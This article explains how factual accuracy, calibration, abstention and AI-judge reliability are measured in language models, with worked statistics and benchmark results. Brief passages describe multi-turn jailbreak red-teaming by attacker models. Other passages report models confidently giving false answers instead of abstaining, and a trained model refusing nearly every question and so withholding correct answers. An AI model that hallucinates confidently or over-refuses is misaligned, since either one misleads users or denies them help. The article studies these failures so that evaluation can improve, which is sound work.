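- *Novelty* is high when the ranking of the models differs from what their scores on older test sets would predict. It equals 1 minus the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings.

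Models made 22% more errors on AutoBencher's questions than on existing sets. Gemini Pro was among the strongest models on existing history tests, but on AutoBencher's questions about the Permian extinction and Fordism it did worse than some far smaller models, including Mistral-7B.

FACT-AUDIT, the adaptive system for testing how well models check claims, looks for weaknesses in reasoning as well as in knowledge. The model must label each claim as factual, non-factual or lacking enough information, and justify the label. Lin and colleagues count a response as a failure if the judge scores it three or lower out of ten. By this measure, Mistral-7B failed 54.8% of its cases and the much larger Qwen2.5-72B failed 16.0%. In 23.3% of its cases, Mistral-7B reached the right verdict but justified it badly, which a test of verdicts alone would have missed.

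In 2026, developers also use adaptive questioners to test how models behave. To test whether Claude follows the document that sets out its intended values, Anthropic assigns an investigator model one of 40 areas, including several on honesty. The investigator invents a scenario, plays the user, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. OpenAI uses attacking models that change tactics over several turns to get harmful help from its assistants. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts the assistant as successful only if it resists every attempt. The score then depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. An assistant that resists 99% of single attempts would resist all of 100 independent attempts only 37% of the time.

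*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes FLAME, a system that automatically writes questions to test factual knowledge but doesn't adapt them to the model being tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro builds a chain of reasoning steps from a textbook chapter, then writes a multiple-choice question that requires those steps. Claude Opus 4.6 checks the steps and the answer. Checking each step is easier than solving the problem from scratch, so this should make the reference answers more reliable. But both models also take the finished test, and having helped write it could affect their scores.

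### From a hard set to everyday use

Suppose 5% of the questions people ask an assistant are hard. It gets 40% of those wrong and 3% of the rest. Its overall error rate is:

(0.05 × 40%) + (0.95 × 3%) = 2% + 2.85% = 4.85%

A tester who used only the hard questions would report a 40% error rate, about eight times the overall rate. The assistant that does better on hard questions can also be worse overall. If a second assistant gets 30% of the hard questions wrong and 4% of the rest, its overall error rate is 5.3%, which is higher than the first assistant's.

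The result depends on how common hard questions are. If they make up 10% of use, the first assistant's rate rises to 6.7%, and if they make up 1%, it falls to about 3.4%. The tester therefore needs a sample of real use to estimate that share. The 40% also has to come from a fair sample of the hard questions people ask. If the tester kept only questions that some model had failed, 40% is probably too high, which would make the overall rate too high as well.

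The same correction works for a test that mixes hard and ordinary questions in the wrong proportions. The tester weights each question by its type's share of real use divided by that type's share of the test. If hard questions are 5% of real use but half of the test, each hard question gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and each ordinary one gets 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The unweighted error rate is 21.5%, and the weighted rate is 4.85% again. Weighting can't recover the overall rate if the test has no ordinary questions.

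Statisticians call this method importance sampling, and Lin and colleagues present FACT-AUDIT as a version of it. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of meeting case *x* in the real world, *q*(*x*) the probability that the questioner produces it, and *F*(*x*) a measure of how badly the model does on it, then:

average of *F* under *p* = average of *F* × *p*/*q* under *q*

Nobody knows *p* or *q* for questions that a language model invents as it goes along, so Lin and colleagues leave out the weights and treat the unweighted average as an upper bound on the model's real weakness. This is reasonable if the search works as intended. The weights average 1 across everything the questioner might produce, so leaving them out overstates the weakness when the questioner produces the cases the model handles badly too often. If the search misses a common weakness, the true figure could be higher than the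 bound.

In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, OpenAI describes a group of tests built around real conversations in which its existing models weren't yet giving ideal responses, and warns that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." It gives a similar warning about its tests for users under 18. These are safety tests, which check whether a response breaks OpenAI's rules on harmful content rather than whether it is factually accurate, but the same reasoning applies to factual questions selected this way.

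The same card shows how selection affects comparisons between models. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a fixed set of prompts that attacking models had written to get past the safety training of earlier GPT models. As OpenAI expected, the earlier models refused less often than Astra, because the prompts were designed to defeat them. Astra also had the advantage of training on attacks of this kind. To see whether it could resist attacks from other sources, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that it hadn't used to produce training data.

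### When hard questions are worth asking

Hard questions are valuable for finding rare failures. If an assistant gives a dangerous answer to one question in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 questions has a 37% chance of missing the problem. Rare questions can also account for a large share of the errors. In the first example above, hard questions are only 5% of use but produce 41% of wrong answers, so a developer who wants to reduce errors has good reason to study them.

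Hard questions also help to separate strong models. In early trials of FLAME, Islam and colleagues found that easy and medium questions barely distinguished the models, so they kept only the hard ones. Part of the reason is statistical. When two assistants each answer 500 questions, chance alone would often produce a gap as large as the one between error rates of 2% and 3%. A gap between 30% and 40% is more than three times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

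This advantage can disappear quickly. One of Anthropic's tests gives Claude a faulty command from a teammate and checks whether Claude consults the documentation before running anything similar. In June, Mythos 5 did worse on the test than Opus 4.8. By July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported a nearly perfect score, which leaves little room to measure further progress. OpenAI introduced its difficult safety tests because models had come close to the top score on the older ones.

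The main objection to using hard questions is that people may mistake the score for the assistant's ordinary error rate, or use it to choose an assistant for everyday work. A comparison between assistants is also unfair if the tester filtered the questions against one of them. The tester can manage these problems by explaining how the questions were chosen and reporting a separate score on ordinary questions.

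Faulty reference answers are harder to deal with, because keeping only the questions a model fails concentrates them. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have a wrong reference answer, and a strong model correctly answers 90% of the other 970. The judge will fail it on 97 of the sound questions and on nearly all of the 30 faulty ones. If the tester keeps only these failures, the share of faulty questions rises from 3% to about 24% (30 of 127). Filtering with a better model raises the share further, because it leaves fewer genuine failures in the set.

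For this reason, Islam and colleagues had experts check a sample of questions that at least one of their two strongest models had got wrong, as well as a random sample. In the random sample, the experts found faulty answers to 3% of the machine learning questions and none of the finance questions. The checks took about 24 minutes per question.

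## How is calibration measured?

A judge's verdicts show how often an assistant is right. To check calibration, the tester also needs to know how confident the assistant was in each answer, but most answers don't include a confidence score. Testers can get one in several ways, which don't all measure the same thing.

### Where the confidence figure comes from

The simplest way to measure calibration is to ask the model how confident it is in each answer and compare that with whether the answer is right. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, describes HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question test that prompts the model for an explanation, an answer and a confidence score. Asking for the score in the same message as the question may change the answer, so some researchers ask for it afterwards. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*,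 did this with small open models, which anyone can download and inspect. Most of the percentages the models gave were close to 100%, which made them a poor guide to which answers were right.

A tester can also get a confidence figure from the probabilities the model computes as it writes. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording. This can understate the model's confidence in the fact. If a model puts 45% on "8 September 2010" and 45% on "September 8, 2010", it is 90% sure of the date, but neither wording reaches 50%. To avoid this problem, a tester can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and record the probability of the token for "yes". Researchers call this figure P(True).

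Training also changes how well calibrated token probabilities are. Charts reprinted by OpenAI show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after learning to predict text, but less so after reinforcement learning. Moon similarly found that in four families of open models, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by about nine percentage points after preference optimization, a training stage that uses pairs of better and worse answers, while accuracy hardly changed. Rescaling the probabilities removed nearly all of the difference in overconfidence, so they still held information about which answers were likely to be correct.

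A tester can also ask the assistant the same question ten times, in fresh chats, and count how many replies agree. If eight of the ten replies say that Edward VI became king in 1547, the tester records the assistant's confidence as 80%. This method works badly for popular misconceptions, because an assistant that has learned a false date may give it every time.

Finally, a judge can rate how sure a reply sounds. "I'm fairly sure it was 1547" might count as 80%. This is the closest of the four to what a user takes away, but another judge might rate the same words at 70%. The judge should rate the wording before it sees the reference answer, because knowing that the reply is wrong could bias its rating. Even abstentions can be hard to recognize. In one part of Moon's test, the judge counted about 20% of replies as abstentions, but only 13% explicitly abstained in their first sentence.

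| Method | What the tester needs | Possible in a closed chat product? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | An extra request | Yes, though ordinary users rarely ask for one |
| Token probabilities, including P(True) | Figures from inside the model | No, though some APIs supply them |
| Agreement across samples | About ten fresh chats per question | Yes, with memory switched off |
| Hedged wording rated by a judge | Only the reply | Yes |

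Evaluators may be able to predict errors nearly as well without token probabilities. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) combined many of these signals using a small statistical model trained on answers already marked right or wrong. In tests on four GPT and Gemini models, the best combination predicted errors better than the best single signal in 30 of 32 comparisons, and the gains began with as few as 100 marked answers. Combinations that used only the text of repeated samples did nearly as well as those that used every signal.

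A combined figure of this kind measures how well an outsider can predict the assistant's mistakes. The figure could be excellent even if every reply sounded equally sure to the user. To find out whether an assistant misleads people about its own reliability, a tester has to measure the confidence it expresses.

### Three measures of the same answers

Suppose an assistant answers 200 questions. It states 90% confidence on 100 of them and gets 75 right, and it states 60% on the other 100 and gets 60 right. It is perfectly calibrated at 60% and overconfident by 15 points at 90%.

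*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average size of these gaps. The tester sorts the answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and weights each gap by the group's size:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

Here it is (0.5 × 0.15) + (0.5 × 0) = 0.075, where 0 is perfect.

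ECE depends on how the tester groups the answers, and small groups inflate it. If a perfectly calibrated assistant gives ten answers at 70% confidence, the share it gets right will differ from 70% by about 11 points on average, by chance alone. ECE uses the absolute size of each gap, so these chance gaps add up instead of canceling out. An assistant can also get a perfect ECE without giving any useful information about which answers are likely to be right. This assistant got 135 of 200 right, so stating 67.5% confidence on every answer would have given it an ECE of zero.

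The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and a wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81. The two groups score:

- at 90%: (0.75 × 0.01) + (0.25 × 0.81) = 0.21
- at 60%: (0.60 × 0.16) + (0.40 × 0.36) = 0.24

The overall Brier score is 0.225. Lower is better, and an assistant that always stated 50% would get 0.25.

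The Brier score gives no reason to exaggerate. If an answer has a chance *q* of being right and the assistant states *p*, the expected score is:

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first part is zero only when the assistant states the true chance. The second part measures how uncertain the result itself was, and it usually makes up most of the score. In the example, miscalibration contributes only 0.011 of the 0.225. An assistant that knows more can therefore get a better Brier score than one that is better calibrated.

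*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The AUROC in the example is 0.585, which is poor, because both groups contain many right and many wrong answers. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, not their size. If the assistant halved every stated confidence, to 45% and 30%, its AUROC would still be 0.585, but its ECE would rise to 0.30.

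One of Moon's experiments shows why a tester should report more than one measure. Moon trained OLMo 3, an open model that had been stating confidence close to 100%, to copy a better-calibrated estimate. In two of three training runs, the model learned to state 29% for almost every answer. Because most of its answers were wrong, lowering its confidence greatly improved its Brier score. But its AUROC was 0.29 lower than that of the estimate it was trained to copy, and users can't tell which answers to doubt when almost all of them have the same stated confidence.

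### What a mistaken judge does to the measures

These calculations assume that the tester knows which answers are right. Suppose instead that a lenient judge grades the 200 answers, passing 96% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. In the 90% group it passes 72 right answers and 7.5 wrong ones, for an apparent accuracy of 79.5%. In the 60% group it passes 57.6 right and 12 wrong, for 69.6%. The assistant then looks less overconfident than it is in the 90% group, and it looks underconfident by almost ten points in the 60% group, where it is well calibrated.

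The last column of this table shows the quite different effect of a strict judge, which is assumed to pass 80% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones. Feng and colleagues measured roughly these rates for a judge that saw only a narrow list of references.

| | True grades | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share right at 90% confidence | 75% | 79.5% | 60.8% |
| Share right at 60% confidence | 60% | 69.6% | 49.2% |
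| ECE | 0.075 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Brier score | 0.225 | 0.197 | 0.293 |
| AUROC | 0.585 | 0.565 | 0.558 |

The lenient judge makes the ECE worse and the Brier score better, although the assistant hasn't changed. It also nearly hides the assistant's overconfidence in the averages. The assistant's average confidence is 75% and its true accuracy is 67.5%, but its judged accuracy is 74.6%. A tester who used the judge's grades and put all 200 answers in one group would report an ECE of less than 0.005.

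The pattern follows from the judge's two error rates. If a share *a* of the answers in a group is right, the lenient judge passes a share of 0.96*a* + 0.30(1 − *a*), or 0.30 + 0.66*a*. This exceeds *a* when *a* is below about 88%, and the excess grows as accuracy falls. The calculation assumes that the judge errs at the same rates in every group. If confident wording makes a judge more likely to pass a wrong answer, its results will understate overconfidence where it is worst.

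Grading errors can also change which method of estimating confidence looks best. Feng and colleagues had two models answer questions and state their confidence. They compared the stated confidence with several rules for adjusting it, and chose the rules with the lowest Brier score. On 141 held-out answers graded by exact match, the chosen rules' Brier score looked 0.239 better than that of the stated confidence, but it was 0.103 worse when people graded the same answers.

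For example, one answer was correct, but exact match marked it wrong because its wording differed from the reference. Raw confidence was 100% and the adjusted figure was 72%. With the correct grade, the squared error is 0 for raw confidence and (0.72 − 1)² = 0.08 for the adjusted figure. The wrong grade changes these errors to 1 and 0.72² = 0.52, so raw confidence scores worse even though it was closer to the truth.

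A grading error shifts the comparison between the two rules by twice the difference in their confidence on that answer, so it has no effect when they give the same confidence. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones, so all its errors favored the less confident rule. If an assistant had used the chosen rules and answered only when its adjusted confidence was above 80%, it would have withheld 57 more correct answers per hundred but only 8 more wrong ones.

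This is strong evidence about exact match and weaker evidence about AI judges. In a repeat with new questions, the gap under human grades shrank to 0.017, which could be chance. Across all the pilot answers, every AI judge that Feng and colleagues tried made the same choice as people, though not always within a single dataset and model. Averaging several runs wouldn't help with a judge that keeps rejecting the same correct answers, because the judge would keep favoring the less confident rule.

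Moon's results also changed with the grader. With an AI judge, the models were six percentage points more likely to answer when their stated confidence was above the threshold in the prompt. With a program that matched text, they were three points less likely. The AI judge agreed with human labels on 97% of a random sample of replies, compared with 84% for the program, so the AI judge's result is more believable.

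### Scoring "I don't know"

A tester can also assess calibration without confidence figures by checking which questions the assistant declines to answer. A well-calibrated assistant should decline questions it would probably get wrong.

Most tests give it no reason to. OpenAI examined ten popular ones and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing could only help. OpenAI's remedy is to state a confidence threshold, *t*, in the question itself. The instructions tell the assistant to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and explain that a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns zero, and a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. As with the penalties described earlier, answering then pays only when the assistant's chance of being right is above *t*. At a threshold of 75%, for example, a mistake costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives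 3.)

Some school exams have long used penalties like these, including earlier versions of the American SAT. OpenAI argues that stating the threshold makes the grading fairer. Otherwise, developers could dispute how heavily to penalize mistakes, and a model suited to one penalty would do badly under another. If the prompt states the threshold, one model can in principle do best at every setting.

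Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) developed the argument further in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. According to Moon, their prompt gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and *t* for an abstention. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − *t* for a right answer, −*t* for a wrong one, and 0 for an abstention. Despite the different numbers, all three versions reward answering in exactly the same cases.

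The penalty matters a lot for the two OpenAI models whose SimpleQA results appeared earlier. The table gives their net scores per hundred questions and three figures that someone might reasonably call a "hallucination rate".

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / abstained | 22% / 26% / 52% | 24% / 75% / 1% |
| Net score, penalty 1 (*t* = 50%) | −4 | −51 |
| Net score, penalty 3 (*t* = 75%) | −56 | −201 |
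| Wrong answers, share of all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong answers, share of questions it didn't get right | 33% | 99% |
| Wrong answers, share of questions it attempted | 54% | 76% |

The newer model's error rate is 26%, 33% or 54%, depending on the denominator. The model gives a false answer to 26% of all questions in the set, 33% of the questions it fails to answer correctly, and 54% of the questions it answers. A published rate is hard to interpret unless the tester states the denominator.

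An assistant that refused every question would score zero and beat both models. On questions this hard, neither model was right often enough to justify answering as many as it did, at least if wrong answers count against a model as much as right answers count for it.

### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* applies this kind of scoring to current models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built its original set of 6,000 questions for Artificial Analysis. The questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities, where mistakes can have serious consequences.

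An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources such as official documentation, then revised or dropped the ambiguous ones. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the system narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It also removed questions that depended on a particular page, such as one asking when the documentation for a version of Python was last modified. Jackson and colleagues tested the questions on models from many leading developers to make sure they were hard enough.

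The models answer from memory, without search. The prompt instructs them to answer only if they are confident and states that abstaining is better than being wrong. A judge then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that it can't be certain without checking a source counts as not attempted.

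The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. Partial answers and abstentions count as zero. It runs from −100 to 100 and uses a penalty of 1, which implies a threshold of 50%. The *hallucination rate* is the number of incorrect answers divided by all the answers that weren't fully correct:

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

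This rate resembles the 33% figure in the SimpleQA table. It can be high even when an assistant rarely gives a false answer, because the denominator excludes correct answers.

At launch in November 2025, only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, although Grok 4 and GPT-5 answered more questions correctly. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refused every question would have come fourth, but none of the models came close to refusing that often.

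The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions, and its scores aren't comparable with those from the original version. The judge is now OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to it in August and made other grading changes, most models' scores on the company's overall index changed by less than a point.

As of December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score and accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. At its highest effort setting, it answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67. But two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, is third with 8%.

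Fable's hallucination rate follows from its other scores. Its accuracy is 12 points higher than its net score, so it answers about 12% of the questions incorrectly. It fails to give a fully correct answer to 21% of the questions, so its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57%. The Gemini models give false answers to at most about 4% of all questions. But neither is among the top three by net score, so each answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly.

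The choice between them depends on how serious a mistake would be. Suppose a cautious model answers 60% of the questions correctly and 1.6% incorrectly, which gives it a hallucination rate of 4%. With a penalty of 1, it scores 58 and Fable scores 67. With a penalty of 3, it scores 55 and Fable scores 43. A user who can easily check the answers might prefer Fable, while someone who has to act on them unchecked might prefer the cautious model.

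Comparing hallucination rates also means comparing models on different questions. Fable's rate covers only the 21% of questions it failed to answer correctly, which are probably among the hardest. The rate for a model that knows less covers more questions, including easier ones where the model may more easily recognize that it doesn't know the answer.

### Calibration or caution?

An assistant's abstention rate doesn't show whether it recognizes which questions it can't answer or just abstains readily on all questions. Suppose it would get 60 of 100 questions right if it had to answer them all, and it declines 40. If those are the 40 it would have got wrong, its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) is 60. If it declines 40 at random, it gets on average 36 right and 24 wrong, for a net score of 12.

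The net score rewards the better choice, but it also rises with knowledge, so it can't isolate calibration. The hallucination rate is a worse guide, because an assistant can bring it to zero by refusing every question. This may help explain how a very small model came third.

Moon's main experiment tested whether models abstain according to the threshold stated in the prompt. It used 12 versions of four small open models and questions about trivia and well-known and obscure subjects. When the prompt stated a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models abstain more often, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

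Some individual decisions were also inconsistent. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 50% should also decline it at 90%, unless its estimate of its chance of answering correctly has changed. On average, the models broke this rule on 13.5% of the questions, and the worst model broke it on 40%.

Poor self-knowledge was only part of the problem. When Moon showed the models their own answers, told them the probability that each was correct, and asked whether to give that answer, their decisions still barely moved with the threshold. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

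Other models have also reacted strongly to wording. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) told models to abstain when their confidence fell below a threshold. A prompt written for GPT-4o hardly worked on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on less than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The paper then tested 20 paraphrases, and 13 of them produced abstention rates above 80% at a threshold of 100%.

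These results don't show that the leading models of late 2026 ignore thresholds. Moon tested models with up to 32 billion parameters, and at a threshold of 75%, one of the largest scored higher than it would have by abstaining on every question. Moon reports that the four frontier models Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, though, all four scored lower than they would have by abstaining on every question.

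The wording effect is a serious concern for AA-Omniscience because its prompt tells models to answer only if they are confident, without saying how confident. One model may answer when it is 50% confident and another only at 95%, so their hallucination rates will differ even if they are equally well calibrated. People using a chat product rarely add such an instruction, so an assistant may also guess more often in everyday use than on the test.

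Training a model to follow the threshold is difficult too. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes earlier attempts to train a single model to handle every threshold, which researchers thought had failed because the training signal was too noisy or the model's capacity too limited. Moon trained OLMo 3 to abstain at two thresholds and then tested it at others. At 75%, it answered only 1% of the questions. When Moon also asked it to reply in a few words, it answered more than 93%. A system prompt that asks for short replies might have a similar effect in a product, which is another reason to test the assistant with its real settings.

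A tester can separate caution from calibration by running the same questions several times. In one run, the assistant must answer every question, which shows how many of the questions it declined in other runs it would have answered correctly. In each of the other runs, the prompt tells the assistant to answer only if its confidence is above a stated threshold, such as 50%, 75% or 90%. As the threshold rises, the assistant should answer fewer questions, and the percentage of its answers that are correct should stay above the threshold.

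Moon's forced-answer run shows how many correct answers a cautious model can withhold. With the "I abstain" line and a threshold of 50%, the final version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of 500 questions, about 155 (32%) of which it would have answered correctly. Moon also tried making the decision outside the models, releasing an answer only when P(True), adjusted using graded answers, was above the threshold. At 50%, this method answered 46% of the questions on average, and 71% of those answers were right. It scored about 18 points per hundred questions, compared with 5 for the models' own decisions.

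The advantage depended on having graded answers to similar questions. When Moon adjusted P(True) using TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the adjusted confidence was too high for the harder questions. At a threshold of 75%, the method did worse than abstaining on every question. Calibration measured on one set of questions may therefore be a poor predictor of an assistant's calibration on another.

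## How often are judges wrong, and in which direction?

All the scores described so far, and the calibration measures, depend on the judge's verdicts. A tester can check those verdicts by having people grade a sample of the same replies and comparing the two sets of grades. Researchers often skip this step. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, cite an analysis of text-generation research in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used an AI judge had checked it against human judgment.

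### Four measures from one table

Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, tested language models on real questions about fire-safety rules that people had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency. GPT-4o graded the answers against the agency's official replies. Two of the researchers then graded GPT-4o's answers themselves, so this comparison covers a model judging its own work:

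| | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

*Raw agreement* is the share of answers that got the same grade from both, which is 61.2% + 27.1% = 88.3%.

Some of this agreement would happen by chance. If the judge had passed 62.1% of the answers at random and the people had passed 72.0% at random, both would have passed 44.7% of the answers (0.621 × 0.720) and both would have failed 10.6% (0.379 × 0.280). They would have agreed on 55.3%. *Cohen's kappa* is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the judge covered:

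kappa = (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553) = 0.74

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The two researchers had a kappa of 0.88 with each other, so they agreed more closely than the judge did with people.

The judge passed 85% of the answers that people accepted (its sensitivity, 61.2/72.0) and failed 97% of those they rejected (its specificity, 27.1/28.0). It was strict, so it underestimated GPT-4o's accuracy by about ten points. Its passes were nearly always right, but people had accepted 28% of the answers it failed (10.8 of 37.9).

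Many of these mistaken failures occurred when the official reply was brief and GPT-4o's answer was more detailed. The judge treated the official reply as complete and marked the extra detail as an error. The rare mistaken passes were vague answers that left out something essential, such as the role of the Ministry of National Defense. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the researchers also had the relevant legal texts and the judge had only the official reply.

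Kappa is also a flawed measure, because it depends on how many of the answers are right. Suppose the same judge, with the same sensitivity and specificity, graded an assistant that was right 95% of the time. Raw agreement would be 86%, almost as high as before, but chance agreement would rise to 78% and kappa would drop to 0.35. *AdversaBench* (2026), a small study in which nearly every reply was a failure, provides an extreme example. One judge failed about 97% of the replies and another failed 90%. They agreed on 87%, slightly less than chance would produce, so their kappa was −0.05.

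Sensitivity and specificity avoid this problem because sensitivity is calculated only from right answers and specificity only from wrong ones. Getting enough wrong answers is difficult, however. A sample of 200 replies from an assistant that is right 95% of the time contains about ten wrong answers, which is too few to reliably tell a specificity of 70% from one of 90%.

### The same judge on different tasks

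Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges. The judges chose the better of two answers, which is a different task from grading one answer as true or false. In one test set, MT-Bench, the right choice is the one that human experts preferred. In another, JudgeBench, it is the answer that is objectively correct. Here are five of the judges, with their rank among the 21 by kappa:

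| Judge | Raw agreement, MT-Bench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 (1st) | 0.84 (2nd) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 (2nd) | 0.88 (1st) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 (5th) | 0.28 (20th) |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.45 (8th) | 0.31 (18th) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.43 (17th) | 0.72 (5th) |

On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge. The average gap was 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement and recommend that researchers treat kappa as the main result.

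Chance can't explain the whole gap on MT-Bench, though. The experts could choose either answer or call a tie, and Norman and colleagues estimate chance agreement at about one-third. By the formula above, raw agreement of 84.9% would then give a kappa of 0.77, well above the 0.51 they report. Their kappa is probably lower because the raw figure leaves out every comparison the experts called a tie, while the kappa seems to include them. An agreement figure is hard to interpret without knowing which cases the researchers dropped.

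The changes in rank matter more to anyone choosing a judge, though MT-Bench exaggerates them. Its kappas all lie between 0.38 and 0.51, compared with 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench, so a small difference can move a judge several places. Llama 3.3 70B was good at predicting which answer experts would like but poor at identifying the correct one. A tester who wants to measure factual accuracy should therefore check the judge on answers with known correct grades, preferably answers of the kind it will grade.

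Repeating the test cannot replace this check, because a judge can be consistent and still be biased or inaccurate. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts each time, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. But it picked the answer in one of the two positions about 69% of the time, even though Norman and colleagues showed it every pair in both orders. Its kappa on JudgeBench was only 0.29.

### Short answers and hard tasks

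Judges do best on short answers with a reference. Chauhan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge and had two people regrade 400 of the answers, half of them right and half wrong. The judge agreed with each person about as closely as the two people agreed with each other. Its kappa was 0.97 with one and 0.93 with the other, compared with 0.95 between the two people.

People and judges both agree less on longer answers. Han and colleagues had three people and 54 judges grade 1,994 answers against references. Many of the questions were about technical support or company documents. The average kappa between two people was 0.80, and the best judges reached 0.81. Han and colleagues also warn against relying on correlation, which many earlier studies used. In their example, a judge that marks every answer about 0.3 points too low has a correlation of 0.95 with people but a kappa of only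 0.45.

Judges do worse when the task is hard and they have no reference. *AgentJudgeBench* tests whether judges can tell if an AI agent called the right software tools in the right order. On the hard tasks, all six judges, from small open models to leading commercial ones, were right 77–82% of the time without a reference. OpenAI's web-searching judge for GPT-5, which also works without references, agreed with people on about 75% of claims.

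Hard questions aren't necessarily hard to grade. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. They then tried 60 versions of the judge, combining ten models, three sets of instructions and two levels of reasoning effort. Every version had the reference answers, and on average they graded 96.5% of Gemini's answers correctly.

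That figure may be somewhat too high. Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated a grade as correct when at least 90% of the versions agreed on it, and graded only the other 47 answers by hand. If nearly all the judges made the same mistake, it would be counted as a correct grade.

### Leniency toward wrong answers

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also found that when judges had minimal instructions, 81% of their errors were passing wrong answers. With long instructions that included principles and worked examples, the share was 52%. Accuracy hardly changed, but the direction of the errors can noticeably affect a score. A judge that is right 96.5% of the time makes 21 mistakes on 600 answers. If it passes 17 wrong answers and fails 4 right ones, the score is 2.2 points too high. If the split is 11 to 10, the score is almost exactly right.

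The choice of judge model mattered even more. On 124 answers where the judges nearly all agreed, Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by passing wrong answers, and GPT-5.5 erred only by failing right ones.

Leniency can be far more severe on open-ended tasks. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes an experiment at the National University of Singapore in which 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs from high-school coding, then judged each other's feedback. The judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. *Beyond Consensus* (2025), the paper on the experiment, calls this "agreeableness bias".

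A judge can have high overall accuracy and still miss most invalid feedback. If 90% of the feedback is valid, a judge that accepts 96% of the valid feedback and catches 25% of the invalid feedback is right 89% of the time. A judge that accepted everything would be right 90% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it also rejected about one in six valid pieces.

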